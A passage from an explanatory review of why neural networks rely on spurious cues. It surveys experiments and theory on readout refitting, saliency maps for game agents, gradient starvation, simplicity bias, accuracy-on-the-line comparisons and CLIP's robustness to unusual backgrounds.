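| Same, with a new readout and a new last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
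| Same, with a new readout and learned pooling | 95.2% |

The new readout removed less than half of the digit's extra influence. Chew and Wang trace most of the remainder to a standard step called global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of responses for each feature, and pooling replaces the grid with its average. They found that the same feature often responded to the object in one part of the grid and to the digit in another, so averaging mixes the two responses.

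The remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and a small added module learns to choose the weights for each picture. This almost eliminated the digit's extra influence. Retraining the last convolutional layer adjusted more parameters but helped less, so greater flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. On Dominoes pictures where the digit was misleading, accuracy was 67.5% with the ordinary readout, 75.6% with a new readout, and 79.0% with both a new readout and learned pooling. On Waterbirds, with a network trained from random weights, the figures were 67.4%, 73.3% and 74.6%. Refitting the readout there raised accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 18 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with a pretrained network. Removing more of the background's influence helped only slightly, so the main limit may have been how well this network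 represented birds.

Learned pooling also depends on the two features being in different parts of the image. It gave no clear advantage on coloured digits, where the shape and the misleading colour occupy the same pixels.

Features that are missing from the last layer may still be available earlier in the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new readout to features selected from all the layers and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

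### Saliency maps

Refitting a readout requires a balanced dataset, which is hard to make for a game. Researchers who study game-playing agents have more often used saliency maps, which colour the parts of a screen that most affect the network's output. There are several ways to make one:

- A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
- A perturbation map shows how much the output changes when a small region is blurred.
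- An object map shows how much it changes when a whole object is covered with the background colour.

A saliency map can show that a region matters, but not what the network uses it for. Delfosse and colleagues describe a Pong map that highlights the ball and both paddles, which would be consistent with either an agent that follows the ball or one that relies on its opponent.

Blurring or covering part of a screen can also produce a picture that would never appear in the game. The network's response to such a picture may be weak evidence of how it behaves in the game.

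*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used these maps. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and 40 of those claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own by editing the state of a game, so that every edited screen was one the game could produce. They used agents trained with A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C.

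In Breakout, a good player can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. The map lit up around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it is moved sideways. Instead, the tunnel's prominence on the map changed with its position, falling when the tunnel was moved left and rising when it was moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

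In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number, randomised it, held it fixed or made it count down. These edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, while the maps barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was at most 0.274. The map correctly marked the score as important to the agent, since changing the number made the agent play worse even though it has no effect on the game. But the map did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward most.

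Also in Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. Enemies close to the player had seemed brighter, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger, but this was mostly the viewer's impression.

These tests cast more doubt on the maps than on the agents. In the tunnel and enemy experiments, Atrey and colleagues measured only how the map changed, so the agent might still have aimed at the moved tunnel or avoided the nearby enemy. They conclude that maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which then need a separate test.

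### Attention and robustness in Breakout

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make maps more reliable by averaging them over many screens and testing the results against behaviour. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Adding up the shares of the pixels in each object gives the proportion of the agent's "attention" that goes to the ball, the paddle, the bricks or the score.

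They tracked these proportions during training for ten agents per algorithm. In Breakout, the agents' attention soon shifted from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle under every algorithm, before their results had noticeably improved. Later, attention to the bricks rose again under DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible future rewards. It ended at about 60% of the total for these two algorithms, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

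Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the four agents, so DQN and QR-DQN were not simply fragile to any change on the screen.

This difference was not visible in the agents' ordinary scores. DQN scored lowest, at about 200 points, but QR-DQN scored about 400, as did A2C and PPO. The main findings on attention also held with three other methods of making the maps.

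The result fits the HackAtari edits, where PPO coped with red bricks but not with a red paddle and ball. An agent seems to be vulnerable to changes in whatever it attends to, so A2C and PPO are robust to new brick colours but not to new colours in general. The evidence linking attention to robustness comes from four algorithms in one game. The algorithms differed in their settings as well as their learning rules, and Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN train on.

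A further test used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents still paid some attention to the useless ball, and in trials where they could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the useless one. Each agent mostly chose the ball it attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

### Editing the representation of a game agent

A more direct test is to change the representation and see whether the agent plays differently. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* for an agent trained on CoinRun. They reduced a hidden layer's activity to a small number of features and identified what several of them responded to, such as buzzsaws and enemies. They then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard at a time. The agent failed more often because of that hazard, which is good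 evidence that they had identified the feature correctly.

They also found that agents trained on more levels had features that were easier to interpret. They proposed that such features develop only when the training data are varied enough to require them. CoinRun's levels vary in their hazards but not in the coin's position, so an agent could have clear features for buzzsaws and still ignore the coin.

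Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When the cheese was outside the region where it had been placed in training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the location of the cheese. They could partly redirect the agent to a place they chose by altering the activity in these channels.

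This network therefore represented the cheese's location, so a lack of that information can't explain why the mouse goes to the corner. The information also had some influence on behavior, since altering it changed the mouse's path. The agent appears to have had more than one goal, with the surroundings affecting which one prevailed. Editing one representation of the cheese gave only partial control over the agent, because the network held several redundant ones.

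### Fractured and entangled representations

All of these studies look for the features behind a particular behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised representations even when the outputs are perfect. The paper calls a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It calls a representation entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves behind the person.

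Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Any unit inside the network can be displayed as a picture in the same way, so researchers can see how the network builds its output.

Researchers took networks from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people repeatedly chose images they found interesting and a program varied the networks that drew them. They then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images. In one example, the Picbreeder network built a skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the units of the network trained to draw the same skull showed a jumble of patterns. When the researchers changed individual weights, the Picbreeder networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of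 the image.

This shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal structures. But it doesn't test brittleness under distribution shift, because the training image covers every pixel the network will ever draw. The harm appeared when the researchers changed the weights, whereas classifiers and game agents fail when the input changes. Picbreeder's networks also differ from those trained by gradient descent in more than the training method, because they grew gradually from simpler networks and people guided them without a fixed target.

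Kumar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the networks a toy setting. They also say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem, and that evolution towards a single fixed target might still produce it. They present the extension to large models as a hypothesis, and expect some readers to question whether it matters.

Later work has so far taken up the idea more than tested it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it in causal terms, as the claim that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but differ when someone intervenes on the process that produced the data. If so, fracture could be a cause of brittleness, since a network might use one mechanism to recognise a bird over water and another to recognise it over land, and have none that works for a new background.

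The Waterbirds experiments partly test that possibility. A network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land still scored 94% on its worst group when the birds were shown against plain grey. Separate mechanisms for each background should have done badly on grey. However, this network had the advantage of ImageNet training, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on networks already identified as fractured using Kumar and colleagues' method.

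## Theory of why training settles on the easy cue

Refitting the readout showed that a network can contain the core feature and still give it too little weight. A classifier with two weights is enough to show how ordinary training causes this. Most of the published theories can be understood as adding one complication to this model.

### The first step of training

Suppose the label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature, *x*₁, always equals *y*. The spurious feature, *x*₂, has size *k*. It equals *ky* on a share *p* of the examples and −*ky* on the rest, which are the exceptions. The classifier answers "cow" when its score is positive:

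score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Multiplying the score by *y* gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the classifier is more confident:

- margin on usual examples = *w*₁ + *kw*₂
- margin on exceptions = *w*₁ − *kw*₂

Logistic regression minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−margin)). Under gradient descent, each example changes *w*₁ in proportion to *yx*₁ and *w*₂ in proportion to *yx*₂. Both changes are multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 + exp(margin)), which is close to 1 for an example the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets confidently right.

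If both weights start at zero, this factor is ½ for every example. The average push is then ½ on *w*₁ and ½*k*(2*p* − 1) on *w*₂. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.95, the spurious weight grows 2.7 times as fast as the core weight. The spurious feature is also three times as large, so its effect on the score grows 8.1 times as fast. After one step, the classifier gets every exception wrong, even though it would have got every example right using the core feature alone.

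After one pass through the data, networks trained on Waterbirds behaved much like this. They did well on average but misclassified nearly every image in the worst group. The match is loose because those networks had many layers and had already been trained on other images.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of very wide networks, a spurious feature gains a similar early lead when it is stronger than the core feature and common in the data. Many methods for choosing training data give each example a single score based on something like its loss. Because of this lead, the score will mostly reflect whether the example fits the spurious feature, and it can't also measure how clearly the example shows the core feature.

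### Data without exceptions

If *p* = 1, every update points in the direction (1, 3), so the spurious weight stays three times as large as the core weight. The weights keep growing, because a larger margin always lowers the loss, but their direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin solution*, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In this example, the solution is (0.1, 0.3), since 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.

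When the cue is reversed, the margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The same happens for any *k* above 1. An ordinary test can't reveal this, because this classifier and (1, 0), which uses only the core feature, both get every ordinary example right.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and the starting weights can determine what happens under a shift. Suppose one classifier starts with weights (3, −1) and another with (−3, 1). Both have a margin of 0 on every ordinary example, so training changes their weights by identical amounts. By the time the margin reaches 5, their weights are (3.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). They have the same loss on every ordinary example, but on reversed examples the first has a margin of 2 and the second a margin of −10. With enough further training, the first would fail on reversed examples too.

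In a real case from genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different choice of stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on new British patients, but their performance varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135).

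In a random-seed experiment, 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a spread of about 0.1 points. Underspecification predicts that failures will vary between training runs even when ordinary scores match this closely. It explains less about CoinRun, where separately trained agents all ran past the coin. That consistency suggests that something in the training favours one of the available rules.

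### Why a few exceptions help slowly

If the data contain exceptions, the weights must satisfy both *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ ≥ 1 and *w*₁ − 3*w*₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that do so are (1, 0), which is the new maximum-margin solution. In the limit, the classifier therefore gives the cue no weight, whether exceptions make up 5% of the data or 0.1%.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why real networks don't learn to ignore the background if a classifier trained on the simplest version of the cow problem does. Part of their answer is that training takes extremely long to reach its limit.

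The calculation is easier with the loss exp(−margin), which behaves similarly. The spurious weight then changes at the rate

*k* · exp(−*w*₁) · [*p* · exp(−*kw*₂) − (1 − *p*) · exp(*kw*₂)].

The first term in the brackets is the push from usual examples, and the second is the push from exceptions. They balance when *w*₂ = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ 2*k*, or about 0.49 in this example. The spurious weight levels off there and never shrinks, so it keeps contributing 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 to the score. The cue loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the margins increase and the pushes weaken.

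In the table, one unit of time is ten training steps with a step size of 0.1. The last column shows how strong the core feature must be, compared with its strength in training, to outweigh a reversed cue.

| Training time | Core weight | Core strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | 1.47 | 100% |
| 41 | 2.94 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 7.36 | 20% |
| 5.7 million | 14.7 | 10% |

After 7.6 units of training time, the classifier gets the training exceptions right. At 41 units, it still misclassifies a reversed example if the animal is more than half hidden. Reducing the cue's relative influence from a fifth to a tenth takes over a thousand times as long as all the training before it.

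Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. They prove that the cue's relative influence falls only as fast as 1 ÷ ln(time), and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. The proof covers linear classifiers under five conditions:

- The core feature always determines the answer.
- Its distribution stays the same after the shift.
- Among examples with the same label, the cue doesn't depend on the details of the core feature.
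- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The cue and the core feature occupy separate parts of the input.

They chose easy conditions so that neither an uninformative core feature nor a complicated cue could explain a failure.

One test of the effect in neural networks used two copies of each image, one with a matching cue and one with a misleading cue. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Because duplicates add no new images, they don't change the maximum-margin solution, and a classifier that had reached that solution would be unaffected. But networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. This happened with a small network on handwritten digits and with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

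The calculation also helps explain why showing a network all groups equally often worked well on Waterbirds. Equal sampling sets *p* = 0.5, which makes the initial push on the spurious weight zero.

### When the limit keeps the cue

Training forever wouldn't always stop the classifier from relying on the cue, even if the core feature always points the right way. Suppose some usual examples are hard, with a core feature of only 0.2, while the few exceptions are all easy, with a core feature of 1. Using only the core feature, a margin of 1 on the hard examples requires a weight of 5. Weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.22 on the cue also give every example a margin of at least 1. They are much smaller overall and are now the maximum-margin solution. With these weights, a hard example with a reversed cue has a margin of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier gets it wrong.

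Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew* and argue that it is common. They found that larger sets of digits or CIFAR-10 images needed larger weights to separate them, and they suspect, without proving it, that this is because larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples. A small group of exceptions is less likely to include the hardest cases, so a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for most of the data and the core feature only as much as the exceptions require.

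Giving the exceptions more weight in the loss doesn't remove a geometric skew, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples are present, not on their weights. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO worked best when they stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

The geometric account also covers some failures that don't fit the usual idea of a spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most pictures in a set of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. They also added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time lowered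 a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27 points. The proofs don't apply directly to these networks, so the geometric explanation is plausible here but less firmly established.

### Gradient starvation

In the small model, an example pushes both weights less once the classifier gets it confidently right, whichever feature made it confident. At a margin of 5, an example pushes the core weight about 1/75 as hard as it did at the start. This is called *gradient starvation*, a term *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

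In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. This happens in the maximum-margin solution without exceptions, where raising *k* from 1 to 3 lowers the core weight from 0.5 to 0.1 although the core feature is unchanged. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two features of unequal strength that are slightly mixed together across the training examples. Their proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

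Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

loss = ordinary loss + (λ ÷ 2) × (output)²

This penalty works perfectly in the small model with exceptions. The penalised loss is lowest when usual examples and exceptions have the same margin, which requires *w*₂ = 0. The classifier can reach this solution with finite weights, so getting there doesn't depend on slow logarithmic growth. Without exceptions, the penalty doesn't change the balance between the features, because every update still points in the direction (1, 3).

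Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the coloured digits, which do contain exceptions, and on hair colour in CelebA.

| Test | Ordinary training | Output penalty | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | 73.0% (trained on grey digits) |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% | 87.8% (group DRO) |

The penalised network still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digit and left only the colour, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in the colour and had also learned the shapes, so it usually went by shape when both were present. This supports the starvation account, in which the main problem is that learning the cue stops the network from learning anything else.

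These scores are an optimistic estimate of how the method would perform in practice. On the coloured digits, the researchers tuned the settings using the shifted test data, and they say that one can't generally assume access to such data. On CelebA, they used a modified penalty with four settings to tune.

### Simplicity bias

Both features in the small model are equally simple, and the model relies on the spurious one because it is larger. A model can also rely on a spurious feature because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A feature needs one piece if all values above zero are cows and all values below are camels, but four if cows and camels alternate in five bands along a line.

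"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simpler of two features when either is enough to determine the answer. The simpler feature separates the classes at a single threshold, while the other divides them into three alternating bands. In experiments with more bands, networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Scrambling the complex features did not change the networks' answers, but scrambling the simple one reduced them to guessing.

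The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard networks classified these perfectly using only the digit, although one could reach 95.4% from the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues measured only outputs, so they couldn't tell whether the networks lacked information about the vehicle or had it but didn't use it. Later work by Kirichenko and colleagues on Dominoes images suggests that both occur, depending on whether the training data contain exceptions to the easy cue.

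Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. When the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and several seven-band features could each give 100%, small networks still relied only on the simple one and scored about 95% on the test. They got at least 98% of their training examples right, so they must have memorised some of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. Networks trained on Waterbirds also seem to have memorised the exceptions to the background cue.

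Applying these results to real photographs depends on a hypothesis, stated by Shah and colleagues, that spurious features tend to be simple. This is plausible for a watermark or a patch of colour, but harder to assess for a forest behind a bird, because nobody can easily count the straight pieces needed to recognise a forest. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier evidence came from partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

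### Additions from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has moved towards networks that learn their own features, but still on very small problems. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a two-layer network trained on data whose core feature is an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single straight boundary can separate the two answers of an exclusive or, but one is enough for the spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature competes with the core one and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always dominates.

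How much a network relies on the easy cue can also depend on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On an artificial task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, networks trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and scored higher on the test. However, Pezeshki and colleagues found that switching to Adam didn't help in their two-dimensional example.

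*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* suggests that the step size affects whether training settles on the easy cue. Its analysis divides an idealised network into a core part and a spurious part. When the network follows the cue, examples that fit the cue produce almost no gradient, so most of the gradient comes from the misclassified exceptions. As the network's outputs grow, the gradient from these exceptions grows for the spurious part but levels off for the core part. Confident mistakes therefore mainly update the spurious part, which caused them. This again requires exceptions in the data.

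### Agents that don't know which game they are in

These theories concern classifiers. Fading gradients presumably matter for game-playing agents too, but *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further problem that comes from acting over many steps.

One example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After training in a few zoos, the robot reads their maps perfectly, so the policy with the highest training reward always uses the map. If the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

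The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense, but the robot doesn't know how to read unfamiliar maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about which environment the robot is in. Many possible environments match everything it saw in training but differ elsewhere. They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*, a game in which the agent faces one of these environments at random without being told which. The best policy for this game has the highest expected reward on new levels if the assumed probabilities of the environments are right. A policy that is optimal in only one of the environments can do arbitrarily worse.

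A simple experiment used pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what an item is, loses a point for each wrong guess, and tries again until it is right. Suppose an item has a 70% chance of being a shirt, a 20% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress. An agent that guesses from most to least likely makes 0.4 wrong guesses on average. A DQN agent instead repeats the same answer, because one guess was always enough on the training pictures. If the item is a coat, it says "shirt" until the game ends. In the experiment, DQN did worse on new pictures than versions that switched to random guesses or eliminated wrong answers, although all three did equally well in training.

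This account predicts that an agent trained on few levels will do badly on new ones even if they come from the same generator, as the CoinRun agents with 100 training levels did. It also predicts that some agents will get stuck repeating an action that doesn't work. The Amidar agents that mostly stood still may be an example, though nobody has tested this explanation on them. An agent that remembers what it has just tried could try something else, as the people playing the edited Atari games did.

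Adding randomness to the policy is not enough in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalised them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours, so it acts more randomly where they disagree. With 200 training levels, it beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as training continued and ended below its random starting policy, while the combined policy didn't deteriorate this way. Training four policies without the penalty helped less, so the gain didn't come only from using several policies.

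The experiments used games that already had a large gap between old and new levels, and four policies only roughly represent all the environments an agent might be in. Moving the coin in CoinRun is also a different kind of test, because no training level had the coin elsewhere. The account could still apply if the agent considered that the reward might come from either the coin or reaching the end, since it might then collect the coin on its way to the end. Resampling the training levels wouldn't teach the agent to consider both, because the coin is at the end in every sample.

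## Comparisons across many models, from classifiers to robots

These theories describe what training tends to do in general, so they predict that separately built systems will fail in similar ways. Most of the experiments so far tested too few networks to check this prediction. Comparisons across dozens or hundreds of models provide a better test, though they usually reveal less about why any one model failed.

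### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Most conditions changed the pictures artificially, for example with blur or noise, but seven used unedited photographs or video frames. One of the seven was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs whose makers copied the procedure behind the original test set as closely as they could. People are about equally accurate on the two sets. All 78 classifiers with ordinary training were less accurate on ImageNetV2, but their scores on the original set predicted their ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly.

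In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 trained models and found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. They plotted each model's accuracy on the usual test against its accuracy after a shift, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change, and then fitted a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

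| Training data | Test after the shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

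On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer or on more pictures moved it along the line but not off it.

In the cow-and-camel example, the classifier that scored higher on the ordinary test did worse after the shift. Under most of these natural shifts, the classifiers were less accurate than on the ordinary test but ranked in about the same order. However, an average can hide a shortcut that matters for only a few pictures, as it did with Waterbirds, and two classifiers at the same point on the line may get different pictures wrong.

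The line also has exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that, like the camera-trap data, comes from the WILDS collection. The task is to spot tumours at a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were about 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, so random starting weights were not the only cause.

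The line can also slope downward, with higher ordinary accuracy going with lower accuracy after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and a classifier fits them by using irrelevant features of the pictures, which can then cause errors when the data change. They also proved when a linear classifier must have a large error after the shift.

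### Effective robustness

Because of the line, a higher score after a shift doesn't show that a training method has made a network more robust. The method may have made it more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A falls from 80% to 75% after a shift, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still ahead on the new photographs but has lost much more of its accuracy. To separate the two effects, they define *effective robustness*:

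effective robustness = (accuracy after the shift) − (accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary score)

Suppose the line predicts 68% for A, whose ordinary score is 80%, and 80% for B, whose ordinary score is 90%. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, and B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. B is still the better choice for someone who only needs to classify the new photographs, because it scores one point higher on them. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general.

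Effective robustness can also make a method look helpful when it lowers accuracy on shifted data. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that picks the worst of several nearly identical video frames. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much a method changes accuracy on the shifted data.

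Most of the robustness methods in their study provided no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small, and more data alone did not guarantee them. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million photographs was 0.2 points below the line.

### Shared weak spots

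These studies compare average scores, so they don't show whether different models fail on the same things. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tests this on 89 models, using photographs sorted by how strongly they show the cues that usually accompany their class. For each class, it measures how much a model's accuracy drops from the photographs with the strongest cues to those with the weakest. The average correlation between two models' drops was 0.69, so models tended to be vulnerable on the same classes. This suggests that the cause lies largely in the photographs, not in the design of a particular network. But photographs without the usual cues may also be harder for every model for other reasons, such as an animal in an odd pose.

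An example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) shows how much a shared weakness can vary in size. The experimenters added random noise to a background region in photographs of loggerhead turtles (about 65 photographs, judging by the percentages).

| Model | Original photographs | Noise on the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97% | 23% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 89% | 54% |
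| CLIP | 85% | 31% |
| Vision transformer | 77% | 46% |

All four lost at least 30 points, and the one that started highest ended lowest. Noise is itself an unusual input, so some of the loss may have little to do with turtles' usual surroundings.

### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, appeared to be far off the line. Its training adjusts two networks until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a sloth", and picks the closest match. It needs no training on ImageNet to do this.

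*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes CLIP's performance on shifted versions of ImageNet as unprecedented. An ordinary ResNet-101, by contrast, scored 77.2% on ImageNet photographs but only 36.6% on ObjectNet and 27.6% on sketches.

Close matches between the test pictures and CLIP's huge training collection explain only a small part of its success on these tests. The researchers retrained CLIP on web pictures after removing enough of those unusually similar to a test set to make the collection about as dissimilar from the test as ImageNet's own training photographs are. The largest loss was 11.1% of the original score, on sketches, followed by 6.0% on a set of artistic renditions.

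The variety of the training data seems to matter more. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, then tested them on classes they had not seen in the test style. Models trained on more styles did better, but still not as well as a model that had seen similar pictures. Training on clip art and paintings greatly improved recognition of sketches, while training on infographics and quick drawings had little effect or made it slightly worse.

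Oddly, a model trained on sketches of some classes did worse on sketches of the other classes than a model trained without any sketches. Perhaps the sketch style had become a cue for the classes that appeared in it, as a water background can for waterbirds, but this is a guess.

CLIP's advantage also depends on its readout. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly when researchers froze its image network and fitted a new readout to ImageNet. The representation had not changed, so the new readout must have given more weight to cues that work mainly on ImageNet. In the Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, refitting the readout on balanced data made a network more robust.

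### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, questioned whether CLIP relies less on misleading cues. Earlier tests usually used pictures chosen because they mislead ImageNet-trained models. CLIP learned from different pictures and may have picked up different cues, which those tests would miss.

Their own test, CounterAnimal, contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each in a common setting and a less common but plausible one. In the opening example, a CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final version of the paper reports that CLIP models with different architectures and training data had learned the same background cues, and that these cues had little influence on ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that larger models and better training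 data helped.

The comparison with ImageNet models is biased against CLIP, whereas the earlier tests were biased against ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues tailored CounterAnimal to CLIP, so it contains cues that CLIP relies on and may miss those that mislead ImageNet models. The results are good evidence that CLIP has shortcuts of its own, but they provide little evidence that it has more of them than ImageNet models do.

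It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. Polar bears on grass may be further away or facing in different directions. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by masking everything but the animal. For two large CLIP models, the gap between common and uncommon settings stayed at around 10% and 6%, so the background can't be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species.

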